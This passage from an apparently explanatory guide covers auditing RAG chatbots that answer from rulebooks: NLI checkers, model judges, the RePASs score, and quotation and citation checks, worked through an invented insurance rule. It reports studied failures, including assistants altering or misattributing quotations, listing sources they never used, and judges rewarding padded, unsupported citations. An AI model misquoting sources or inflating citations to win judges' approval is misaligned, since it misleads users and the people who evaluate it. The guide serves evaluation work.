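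The third match is the weakest. "Neutral" means only that this premise neither supports nor contradicts the statement, and another provision might do either. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) compared requirements from different regulators in the life sciences and included cases where one regulator was silent. In this small pilot, an NLI method scored 0.025 on those cases (on F1, where 1 is perfect), while a language model given an explicit definition of silence scored 0.778. The researchers attribute the low score to the NLI labels, which have no class for silence, and doubt that a stronger classifier would help without training for the task.

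Most ordinary NLI training pairs are also simpler than a real answer paired with a real document. MiniCheck, a small checker, was therefore trained on harder examples. In one method, GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then wrote a document that included all the sentences, and rewrote it with one missing so that it no longer supported the claim. Because the same claim appeared as both supported and unsupported, the checker could learn to tell the two cases apart only by tracking the details. A second method removed sentences one at a time from human-written documents.

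Training on about 14,000 such examples, plus 21,000 from an existing NLI collection, brought a model with 770 million parameters close to GPT-4. The small model's balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a model passes and the share of unsupported claims it flags. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

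MiniCheck has two limits that matter for rulebooks. It returns only "supported" or "unsupported", because contradictions were rare in the benchmark, so a person still has to separate fabrications from contradictions. Its synthetic examples also train it to detect when necessary evidence is missing, but not when an additional provision defeats a claim. For example, deleting 7.2 from the insurance rule leaves the support for "30 days" intact.

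Progress since then has been modest. In November 2026 the two best checkers on the benchmark, which now has eleven datasets instead of ten, had nearly the same score. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports 79.51% for its own system and 79.5% for nimble-v4-max, a model with 27 billion parameters. Both scored only about 60% on the hardest dataset, which contains experts' questions.

Training on a firm's own kind of text helps, though perhaps less than the largest reported gain suggests. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a larger MiniCheck model on financial claims and raised its accuracy from 72% to 87% on data of the same type. Accuracy rose less on two other financial collections, from 69% to 76% and from 59% to 63%.

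### Language models as judges

A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to check an answer. Its prompt contains the source, the question, the answer and a definition of each verdict. Under the prompt in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), the judge checks whether the article supports every part of the answer, accepting direct inferences and remarks that make no specific factual claim. It must reason step by step before giving a verdict in a fixed format. RAGAS, a common evaluation toolkit, checks each claim separately. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) summarises the method as having the judge split the answer into short statements and then give a yes-or-no verdict on each. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that receive a yes.

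The main advantage of a judge is that an auditor can define what counts as supported. For example, the auditor can specify in the prompt that a statement is unsupported if it replaces "must" with "should", a rule that would be hard to build into a classifier. The results then depend on how the definition is worded. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) found that RAGAS counted arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported, along with the sentence "I don't have that information", because neither appeared in the context. By that standard, "the insurer has until 19 April" is unsupported even when the date follows from the rule and the policyholder's question. On 20 responses labelled by hand, RAGAS agreed with the human label on 15, and a judge with purpose-written instructions agreed on 19.

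The same study repeated its scoring with a stronger judge from the same model family. The stronger judge found many more added claims, and the comparison between the two models under test gave a different result. An auditor should record the judge's exact version and prompt with every score, and compare its verdicts with experts' verdicts before relying on it.

Style can also affect a judge's score. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about a company's net cash from operations in 2023. The source was a table row with two amounts, $5,641 and $9,108, and no years. One model answered "$5,641" and got a faithfulness score of 0.20. Another gave $9,108 in a full sentence and got 1.00. Neither model could have known which amount was right, so the scores should have been equal. Caillaut and colleagues suspect that the judge penalised the short answer.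 The judge also presumably estimated the score instead of counting claims, since 0.20 would mean that one claim in five was supported and the short answer made only one claim.

Faithfulness judges may also make mistakes with modal verbs. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that language models treat words such as "must" as a strong sign of obligation whatever the context, and often miss obligations expressed in softer words. The study did not test faithfulness judges, but a judge with this bias could reject "the insurer has 30 days to reach its decision" as too weak to express an obligation.

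Some detectors put the same question to the model several times and flag disagreement among the answers, without checking the source. This tests whether the answers are consistent, but not whether the source supports them. A model that learned a 45-day limit that has since been superseded can give that limit every time, and the detector won't flag it.

### A separate test for each kind of claim

An NLI model can have the right passage and still fail on a claim such as "Gross margin was 62.4%", because no sentence or table cell gives the margin. Someone has to calculate it. Guo and colleagues designed FinGround around this problem. It sends each of its six types of financial claim to a separate test:

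| Type | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Total revenue was $42.3 billion" | Match the value to a table cell |
| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | Extract and compare the period |
| Entity-attribute | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | Match the name to the role |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | Recalculate the change |
| Regulatory | "Per SEC Rule 10b-5 requirements" | Look up the rule in a database |
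| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | Reconstruct the formula and recalculate |

For a computational claim, the software picks the implied formula from 47 templates, fetches the inputs from the tables and repeats the calculation, with a tolerance of 0.5% for rounding. If revenue was $50 million and the cost of sales was $20.95 million, the gross margin is (50 − 20.95)/50, or 58.1%, so a claim that it was 62.4% fails.

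Computational claims were wrong 28.4% of the time, more often than any other type. FinGround's F1 score on them was 90.2 out of 100, compared with 58.4 for FActScore, which treats all claims the same way and was given the same passages. When Guo and colleagues removed the claim types from their system, the rate of hallucinated claims in its final answers doubled on one dataset, from 3.6% to 7.2%.

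If no passage matches a claim, the system sensibly marks it "unverifiable" and searches again. Guo and colleagues reject passing such claims by default, because finding no evidence against a claim does not support it.

It is weakest when a wrong value is close to the right one, catching only 71.4% of 50 claims whose values were off by 5% or less. Giving a 30-day legal deadline as "31 days" is an error of this kind, and legal deadlines can't be rounded.

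To use this approach on a rulebook, a firm would need some types of its own. Software can calculate dates exactly (30 days from 20 March is 19 April) and compare the modal verb in a claim with the one in the provision, which would catch a "should" that replaced a "must". Conditions are harder to check. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) cites earlier work showing that obligations often sit inside conditions and exceptions that simple pattern matching misses. A test of the verb alone would pass "Where it suspects fraud, the insurer must decide within 90 days", even though this omits the requirement of written notice.

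### RePASs, a score built for rulebooks

Gokhan and colleagues combined both directions of comparison in one score, the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score (RePASs). They developed it along with ObliQA, a collection of 27,869 questions on 40 documents, totalling about 640,000 words, from Abu Dhabi's international financial centre.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions from passages that contain obligations. For questions that span several passages, the researchers first grouped related rules under 69 topics. An NLI model then filtered the question-passage pairs, with the passage as premise and the question as hypothesis. It dropped pairs it classified as contradictions and neutral pairs that were closer to contradiction than to entailment. This is an odd use of NLI, because a question is not a claim that a passage could entail.

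Experts from the financial centre reviewed 991 of the questions and accepted them all as questions they would expect. Of the 1,847 passages attached to those questions, they judged 86.9% relevant, 9.1% indirectly relevant, and 3.5% irrelevant, and marked the remaining eight as null. This is good evidence that the attached passages belong there, but the categories didn't cover passages that should have been attached and weren't, so the review can't show that the data includes every exception a question needs. Deußer and colleagues also found that the published training and test sets draw on the same documents, which inflates the results of search models trained on them, so they divided the data again by document.

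RePASs does not need a model answer to compare with. It splits the generated answer and the source passages into sentences, and an NLI model compares every pair. Write $P_{\text{ent}}(x, y)$ for the probability that $x$ entails $y$, and $P_{\text{con}}(x, y)$ for the probability that $x$ contradicts $y$. For an answer with $N$ sentences $a_i$ and source sentences $p_j$, the entailment score takes the best support for each answer sentence and averages the results:

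$$E_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j P_{\text{ent}}(p_j, a_i)$$

The contradiction score does the same with the strongest conflict:

$$C_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j P_{\text{con}}(p_j, a_i)$$

The third part looks for omissions. A classifier, which the researchers trained on sentences that GPT-4 had labelled, picks out the $M$ source sentences $o_k$ that state obligations. A larger NLI model then tests whether some answer sentence entails each one, and an obligation counts as covered if the probability exceeds 0.7:

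$$OC_s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \left[\max_l P_{\text{ent}}(a_l, o_k) > 0.7\right]$$

The direction has changed here. A vague sentence may follow from a rule, but the rule doesn't follow from the vague sentence. The composite is

$$\text{RePASs} = \frac{E_s - C_s + OC_s + 1}{3}$$

Adding 1 and dividing by 3 puts the result between 0 and 1. An answer with no support, no contradictions and no coverage scores 0.33, so 0.5 is a weaker score than it would be on a scale where such an answer scored 0.

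Suppose the chatbot answers the policyholder's question with two sentences: "An insurer must decide a claim within 30 days of receiving proof of loss. If it suspects fraud, it may take longer." The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Source sentence | Entails sentence 1 | Contradicts sentence 1 | Entails sentence 2 | Contradicts sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
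| 7.2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 7.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Highest | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The entailment score is (0.95 + 0.40)/2 = 0.675, and the contradiction score is (0.05 + 0.60)/2 = 0.325. The source states two obligations, 7.1 and 7.2. The first answer sentence covers 7.1. The second does not cover 7.2, because "may take longer" gives neither the 90 days nor the written notice. Coverage is therefore 1/2, and

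$$\text{RePASs} = \frac{0.675 - 0.325 + 0.5 + 1}{3} = 0.617$$

If the chatbot had replied only, "The insurer may ask for further documents once," it would have restated 7.3 and ignored the question. With an entailment score of 0.90, a contradiction score of 0.05 and no coverage, this reply would also get 0.617, even though it is useless to the policyholder and the first answer needs a correction to only one sentence.

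Real systems show the same effect. The table gives two results from *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (Rayo, de la Rosa and Garrido, 2025) and two from Deußer and colleagues. The studies used different test questions, so results are comparable only within each study.

| System | $E_s$ | $C_s$ | $OC_s$ | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayo and colleagues, baseline | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
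| Rayo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Deußer and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0.877 | 0.735 |
| Deußer and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.926 | 0.157 | 0.409 | 0.725 |

DeepSeek-R1 covered more than twice as many obligations as Qwen2.5, but its contradiction score was also more than twice as high. A compliance officer might reasonably prefer either model but would want to know about this trade-off, so Deußer and colleagues report all three parts of the composite score. They also found that models given no passages scored within 0.011 of the same models with retrieval, so a high composite score does not show that an answer came from the rulebook.

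Coverage also doesn't fully measure what a user needs. It counts every obligation in the retrieved passages, whether or not the question calls for it, so an irrelevant passage lowers the score of a good answer. If the search misses 7.2, the score doesn't reflect the omission. The classifier may also skip 7.3 because it is worded as a permission, even though "once" forbids a second request. An expert's list of required passages for each question avoids all three problems.

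### Where sentence-by-sentence comparison breaks down

In the worked example, the contradiction score of 0.60 came from comparing the answer with 7.1, which allows no more than 30 days. But 7.2 lets the insurer take longer after a written notice. The second answer sentence is too loose, but part of its penalty comes from mentioning an exception at all. The opposite error, passing an answer that leaves out the exception, is worse. If a policyholder with a fraud notice gets the answer "30 days", 7.1 entails it almost perfectly, and no comparison with 7.1 alone will reveal the problem. *The Warrant Gap* calls such evidence an "undercutter", meaning that it supports the claim locally but missing conditions or omitted context defeat it. The paper's repair for over-splitting does not solve this case.

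Some correct claims depend on two provisions. "A fraud notice gives the insurer 60 extra days" follows from 7.1 and 7.2 together but from neither alone, so comparing single sentences would show no support for it. Such a comparison would also miss a source obligation that the answer spreads over two sentences.

Defined terms cause a similar failure. If "proof of loss" is defined in a glossary, an answer that explains it as "the papers that show your loss and its amount" has no support in 7.1, so the checker needs the definition alongside the rule. Even 7.2 is incomplete by itself, because the insurer appears there only as "it" and is identified in 7.1.

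The results for expert answers suggest that false alarms are common. Gokhan and colleagues evaluated answers that the financial centre's own experts had written, and the composite score was 0.81, compared with 0.47 for the researchers' best GPT-4 system. The experts' answers covered every obligation, but their contradiction score was 0.33. The answers also seem to have followed the source's wording closely, because the ROUGE score indicates that every word of one text appears in the other. Much of that 0.33 therefore comes from false alarms, unless the experts often contradicted rules they were nearly quoting.

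Long court judgments make the noise worse. Deußer and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Australian cases. Contradiction scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, compared with 0.13 to 0.37 for the Abu Dhabi rulebooks, even though the search found the right passage far more often in the Australian cases. A judgment sets out arguments that the court later rejects, and a correct summary of the ruling contradicts those arguments.

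A longer source by itself adds to the problem because the formula keeps only the strongest conflict. If each unrelated source sentence independently had a 2% chance of producing a false contradiction, an answer sentence would have an 18% chance of at least one false contradiction when checked against ten such sentences, and an 87% chance when checked against a hundred.

A checker can avoid some of these errors by reading the whole provision with its exceptions and definitions, as MiniCheck and most model judges can. For court judgments, an auditor can first mark the paragraphs where the court states its own conclusions, then compare the answer with those.

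## Checking quotations and citations

When an answer quotes a rule or cites a paragraph number, software can look up whether the paragraph exists and compare the quoted words with the stored text. These checks require no interpretation, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and whether a claim without a citation needed one.

In the invented insurance rule, 7.1 sets the 30-day limit, 7.2 sets the 90-day limit after a written fraud notice, and 7.3 allows one request for further documents. Suppose a chatbot's answer about this rule contains four sentences, each with a different fault:

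| Sentence in the answer | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A late insurer must pay interest (7.4). | Does the cited provision exist? | No. The rule ends at 7.3. |
| An insurer "should decide a claim within 30 days" (7.1). | Is the quotation exact? | No. The rule has "must". |
| The insurer may ask for further documents twice (7.3). | Does the passage support the claim? | No. It allows one request. |
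| After a written fraud notice, the insurer has 90 days. | Does every claim that needs a citation have one? | No. The claim is true but does not cite 7.2. |

An auditor should report the four results separately, because a high score on one is weak evidence of high scores on the others. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, argues that the usual display of citations often shows only that a source exists, and sometimes doesn't reliably show even that. None of the four checks establishes whether an authority applies to the user's case.

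The auditor also has to decide beforehand which claims need a citation. A workable rule is to require one for any claim where an error would be material.

### Comparing a quotation with the stored text

An exact-match check takes four steps:

1. Extract each quotation together with the provision it cites.
2. Convert variants of spacing and punctuation in both texts to one form, such as curly and straight quotation marks, long and short dashes, and line breaks. Do not delete punctuation, because "1.5%" would become "15%".
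3. Search the cited provision, then the rest of the document, then earlier versions.
4. If nothing matches, find the closest passage and report the smallest difference.

The usual measure for the last step is edit distance, the fewest changes that turn one text into the other. Let $D(i,j)$ be the fewest word changes that turn the first $i$ words of the quotation into the first $j$ words of a source passage. Then

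$$D(i,j) = \min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j]\,\}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the words at those positions, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The three options delete a word, insert one, and keep or replace one. The calculation starts from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$.

If the chatbot quotes all 14 words of 7.1 but changes "must" to "should", the word-level edit distance is 1. The report should show the changed word rather than a similarity score, because the score would still be 93%, as it would with ROUGE.

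The place where the software finds the words helps to identify the fault:

| Search result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Match in the cited provision | None in the wording |
| Match in another provision | Wrong citation |
| Match only in an earlier version | Outdated text |
| Close match | Altered quotation |
| No close match | Invented quotation |

When a quotation contains an ellipsis, software can check that each quoted part appears in the source in the right order, but a person should read the omitted words because they may contain a condition.

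### Altered quotations in news answers

In February 2025 the BBC published a test of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news when given access to its website. BBC journalists reviewed the answers. According to Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster prompted the assistants to use its own material where possible. Journalists evaluated 2,709 responses in 14 languages and found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 responses that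 contained direct quotations. The figure was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least.

The 12% and the 13% aren't directly comparable because the first study counted quotations, while the second counted responses and included only problems that the journalists considered significant. A response with five quotations has more chances to fail than a response with one, so we can't tell from these figures whether quoting improved. On the BBC's own questions, the share of responses with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, but the assistants' versions had also changed.

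Some of the misquotations changed the meaning. A union leader had complained of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation", although mitigation can take forms other than compensation. Another Perplexity answer included a quotation, with no named speaker, saying that the criteria for joining the European Union "remain unmet". In the source, the European Parliament had called them "not up for negotiation". Exact matching would have flagged both quotations. A firm should not accept even small differences, because the second quotation changed the meaning by altering only the end of the sentence.

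### Counting right and missing citations

Auditors can score an answer's citations against a list of the provisions it should cite. Precision is the share of the answer's citations that are on the list. Recall is the share of the list that the answer cites. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose an expert lists 7.1 and 7.2 for the question of how long the insurer has to decide. Here are three possible answers:

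| Provisions cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 7.1, 7.2, 7.3, 7.4 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| 7.1, 7.3, 7.4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |

The first two answers get the same F1, but one leaves out the fraud exception, while the other adds an irrelevant provision and an invented one. An auditor should therefore report precision and recall as well as F1.

None of these scores measures whether a citation is attached to the right claim. An answer that cites 7.2 for the 30-day limit and 7.1 for the 90-day limit would get a perfect F1. A checker has to examine each claim together with its citation to catch this error.

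### When judges reward extra citations

In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared citation F1 with the scores of model judges. Their 2,138 questions about how financial rules apply come with official answers published by two European Union authorities, the European Banking Authority (1,868) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (270).

Two 70-billion-parameter models first answered the questions. Their prompts named the legal act and gave the background but did not include the text of the law, so the test was closed-book. Three model judges compared each answer with the official one and scored it from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance to the topic and citation quality. Average scores were 4.1 to 4.6 for relevance but only 1.9 to 2.4 for accuracy.

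The researchers then selected 359 questions on which all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one judge preferred it strongly. They made the worse answer in each pair worse still, using four kinds of corruption:

- A law swap keeps the article number but names a different law.
- An article swap keeps the law but changes the article, for example from 28(3) to 126(3).
- An invented citation refers to a law that does not exist, such as a regulation dated 2039.
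- Invented text adds a false rule, such as an exemption for branches with fewer than 50 employees.

They used these pairs to train a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two variants, Dr. DPO and GRPO, use both answers in each pair. The table gives the results on 100 questions kept out of training.

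| Model | Judges' overall score (1–5) | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 1.959 | 0.245 | – | – |
| SFT | 2.281 | 0.181 | 5.11 | 299.7 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 0.229 | 1.59 | 236.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 0.223 | 1.93 | 222.5 |
| GRPO | 2.056 | 0.229 | 1.79 | 200.2 |

SFT had the highest judge score but the lowest citation F1. It produced about three times as many citations as the other methods, and Rakhmasari and colleagues describe most of SFT's citations as unsupported. Its largest lead over DPO was on the judges' score for citation quality (2.17 against 1.83), while the two tied on accuracy at 1.59. The judges apparently treated having many citations as a sign of careful sourcing.

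The judges also disagreed about what a good citation was. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement on citation quality was 0.014 for one pair of judges and no higher than 0.413 for any pair. Agreement on accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.78.

Citation F1 counts a citation as correct only if the official answer also contains it, so a sound reference that the authority did not mention lowers the score. The study does not report precision and recall separately for these models, so it's hard to tell how many of SFT's extra citations were invented and how many were sound but absent from the official answer.

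One published example shows both problems. The question was whether Article 97(1)(b) of the EU's payment services directive applies when a credit line covers the payer's funds. This article requires strong customer authentication, meaning extra proof of the payer's identity. The official answer is yes. SFT's answer had 415 words and seven citations, treated the point as not covered by the article, and concluded only tentatively that authentication should apply. The judges still gave it a higher citation score than GRPO's correct 24-word answer, which had one citation.

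The GRPO model cited only Article 97(1)(b), which the question had already named. The official answer also relies on two other provisions of the directive and a point in its annex. Measured against all four, the model's citations had a precision of 1, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.4. An auditor should exclude provisions named in the question, or score them separately, because a model can cite them by copying the question.

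The results are stronger evidence against relying on judges than for this training. All four methods scored lower on citation F1 than the untrained model. A version of DPO trained only on law swaps reached 0.251, but with 100 questions, the difference from the untrained model's 0.245 is too small to count as an improvement.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Looking up each citation removes invented ones, but a real source may still not contain the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built SourceCheckup to measure this. They ran seven models on 800 common medical questions and used the tool to check about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Doctors' independent assessments supported the tool's results.

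Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

These two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster, with several in some responses and none in many others. If each response contained five statements and 30% of all statements were unsupported at random, about 83% of responses would contain at least one unsupported statement. The actual share was much lower.

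Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI, describes an earlier round of the same research that more clearly separates whether a source exists from whether it supports the statement. For four of the five models tested, a significant share of the web addresses they gave did not work. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first, did not have this problem, but up to 30% of its statements still lacked support. These models are now old, so these rates don't describe current ones. A firm that confirms all its citations lead to real pages has checked only the first of the four questions.

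In the EBU and BBC study, too, sourcing caused significant problems in 31% of all responses, more than any other fault. The figure for Gemini was 72%, partly because 42% of its responses had no link to a specific page. Perplexity tended to list sources it didn't use, which the Finnish broadcaster Yle called "ceremonial citations". When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The unused ones included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

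### Letting software insert the quotation

A language model generates a quotation token by token, like any other text, and can change a word. Some systems avoid this by having software copy the passage from the source. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes Matt Yeung's version, "Deterministic Quoting", which includes direct quotations from the documents with each answer.

Anthropic offers a similar feature for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's announcement, software splits the supplied documents into sentences, and the model refers to those sentences as it writes. Software then extracts the cited text. Anthropic promises in the feature's documentation, *Citations*, that citations will "contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This ensures that the cited passage exists and that the extracted text is exact.

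The feature does not guarantee that every claim has a citation. In an example that extracts values for a list of fields, Anthropic tells developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither. The model also writes the sentence beside the quotation, so an exact copy of 7.1 could appear beside the claim that the insurer "should" decide within 30 days.

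Another design controls the model while it writes. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They developed it with aircraft maintenance in mind, where staff must follow approved manuals and a paraphrase may break the procedure. An opening square bracket switches the model into a copying mode. At each step, software allows only tokens that continue a word-for-word passage from the retrieved documents, or a closing bracket, which returns the model to ordinary writing. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.

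If the model opens a bracket and writes "within", the software lets it write "30" or "90" next but not "20", because only the first two follow "within" in the insurance rule. This prevents invented numbers, but the model can still choose the limit for suspected fraud when the user asked about an ordinary claim.

According to Signé and colleagues, earlier methods that mix free text with quotations reproduced the quoted text exactly less than 40% of the time in technical fields. Their own method was nearly perfect with every model they tried, though it scored lower on measures of fluency. The aviation test set takes its aeronautics and space questions from a general reading-comprehension collection, so the method still needs testing on real maintenance manuals. The guarantee also covers only text inside the brackets, and the method doesn't force the model to use them.

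VerbatimRAG, a stricter design, returns only passages copied from the source. In *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), its developers applied it to research papers and labelled it "hallucination-free". They marked the most relevant words in 100 retrieved chunks and compared them with the words that different models selected. The best model's F1, calculated over words instead of citations, was 53.6 out of 100.

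Some of the shortfall is probably due to the difficulty of the task, which Recski and colleagues found subjective even for specialists. For one search, they kept a single sentence, about 2% of the chunk, but they kept 76% of another chunk. A rulebook should be easier if an expert has already listed the passages that each answer needs. But the score shows that a system can copy every word correctly and still often select the wrong ones.

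All of these designs copy from the stored text, which may differ from the official version. When Recski and colleagues converted their papers from PDF, the software replaced some formulas with placeholders. A quotation from a rulebook converted this way could match the stored copy exactly but lack the formula for what a firm owes.

### What an exact quotation leaves open

Having software copy passages verbatim is a good way to preserve their wording. Reviewers don't need to check whether "must" became "should" in a copied passage, so they can concentrate on whether it is the right passage. Several errors are still possible.

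An exact quotation can be out of date. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU and BBC study, describes an answer in which Copilot said NATO had 30 members. Copilot accurately cited a 2023 article, but Sweden had joined since then and the alliance had 32 members. If the firm's index still holds the 45-day version of 7.1, exact matching will pass a quotation of "45 days". The firm can prevent this only by recording when each version applies and searching the version that applied on the relevant date.

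A quoted passage can also be irrelevant to the question. An exact quotation of 7.3 does not answer a policyholder's question about how long the insurer has to decide. Legal research tools gave misgrounded answers, which cited real cases that did not support their claims. A quotation may also be attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT attributed the phrase "balanced and fair", about a minerals deal, to Ukraine's president, when the economy minister had said it. A chatbot could make the same mistake with a court judgment by quoting the losing party's argument as the court's view.

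The most dangerous error in quoting a rulebook is starting too late or stopping too early. "It must decide within 90 days" is an exact, continuous quotation from 7.2, but without the condition about written notice it appears to give every insurer 90 days. Quoting 7.1 alone has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the fraud exception. The toolkit gives a similar example from climate reporting, in which ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but only 29 of the events had enough data to analyse, so the share was 25 out of 29.

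A firm can reduce this risk by letting software quote only whole provisions and by linking each provision to its exceptions and definitions. A quotation of 7.1 would then always include 7.2. Together they are only 32 words, but a real provision with its exceptions can fill several pages, and many users will read the chatbot's summary instead. The auditor therefore still has to check each claim in the summary, even if every quotation below it is exact.

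## How far the checker can be trusted

Every checker makes mistakes. An auditor can estimate how many by running it on answers whose faults are already known, either because experts found them or because the auditor inserted them.

### Comparing the checker with experts

To validate a checker, the auditor takes real answers from the chatbot and has two experts label each one separately, without seeing the checker's verdicts. The experts resolve any disagreements over labels, and the auditor compares the agreed labels with the verdicts. Nobody should have used these answers while writing the checker's prompt, because a prompt tuned on certain answers will do better on them than on new ones.

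Suppose the experts find errors in 20 of 100 answers about the invented insurance rule:

| | Experts found an error | Experts found none |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flagged the answer | 15 | 8 |
| Checker passed the answer | 5 | 72 |

The checker flagged 15 of the 20 real errors, a sensitivity of 75%, and passed 72 of the 80 sound answers, a specificity of 90%. The sensitivity is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%.

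The experts and the checker agree on 87 answers. This is less impressive than it sounds, since a checker that passed everything would agree with the experts on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the experts and the checker gave verdicts at random but at their actual rates. The experts fault 20% of answers and the checker flags 23%, so $p_e$ is 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.80 × 0.77, or 0.662. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.662)/(1 − 0.662), or 0.62. The checker that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

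When errors are rare, kappa can understate how well the checker performs. If 2 of 100 answers contain errors, and the checker flags one of them and one sound answer, agreement is 98% but kappa is only 0.49. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) reports a case in which repeated verdicts on one question agreed 99.8% of the time but kappa was 0.523. An auditor should therefore report kappa together with the numbers of errors flagged, errors missed, sound answers flagged and sound answers passed.

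In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), FaithJudge, the model judge behind the leaderboard of that name, flagged 322 of 396 summaries that human annotators had marked as clearly hallucinated (81%) and passed 176 of 203 that they had marked as consistent (87%). It also passed 50 of 84 summaries whose worst fault was adding a true statement that was not in the article. This judge would be much too lenient for an audit that counts true additions as errors.

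A checker's measured accuracy depends on whose labels count as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts 51% of the time. An auditor should decide whose labels count as correct before seeing any of the checker's verdicts.

A checker that scores well on someone else's documents still needs this test. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four ready-made checkers on reviews of scientific papers, where a checker has to compare the reviewer's claims with a long technical text. All four did about as well as chance at telling whether a review contained a false claim.

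### Planting errors in sound answers

Twenty errors are too few to show whether a checker misses most omissions, and finding more takes a long time if the chatbot is usually right. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) argues for planting errors instead, because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label.

A planted-error test starts with answers that experts have confirmed as sound. The auditor copies each answer, makes one known change and records whether the checker flags the copy. Take the answer "Your insurer must decide within 30 days of receiving proof of loss, or within 90 days if it has told you in writing that it suspects fraud." Useful changes include:

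- replacing "must" with "should"
- replacing "30" with "31"
- replacing "receiving proof of loss" with "your filing the claim"
- deleting "in writing"
- deleting the part about fraud
- adding "If it is late, it must pay you interest"

The auditor mixes the altered answers with untouched ones and with harmless rewordings, such as "has to" for "must". Without the rewordings, a checker could do well by flagging any text that looked edited. Someone also has to confirm that each alteration changes the meaning. Lin and colleagues had a language model compare each altered sentence with the original and discarded any that still meant the same.

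The test measures the checker's sensitivity to each kind of error separately. If a checker flagged 48 of 50 changed numbers but only 12 of 50 deleted exceptions, the auditor would know that experts had to look for omissions themselves.

These sensitivities may not hold for natural errors. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) points out that planted errors reflect the procedure that created them, and a checker may learn or exploit traces of that procedure. The auditor also tends to plant the errors that come to mind, and the checker's designers probably thought of the same ones.

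*GridAnchor* (2026) tested detectors that monitor messages between AI agents controlling energy systems. On planted errors and errors that spread from them, the two best detectors scored 0.846 and 0.837 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers also counted natural hallucinations, the scores fell to 0.457 and 0.489, even though errors had become more common, which normally raises this score. Energy messages are very different from answers about a rulebook, so only the direction of the result is likely to carry over.

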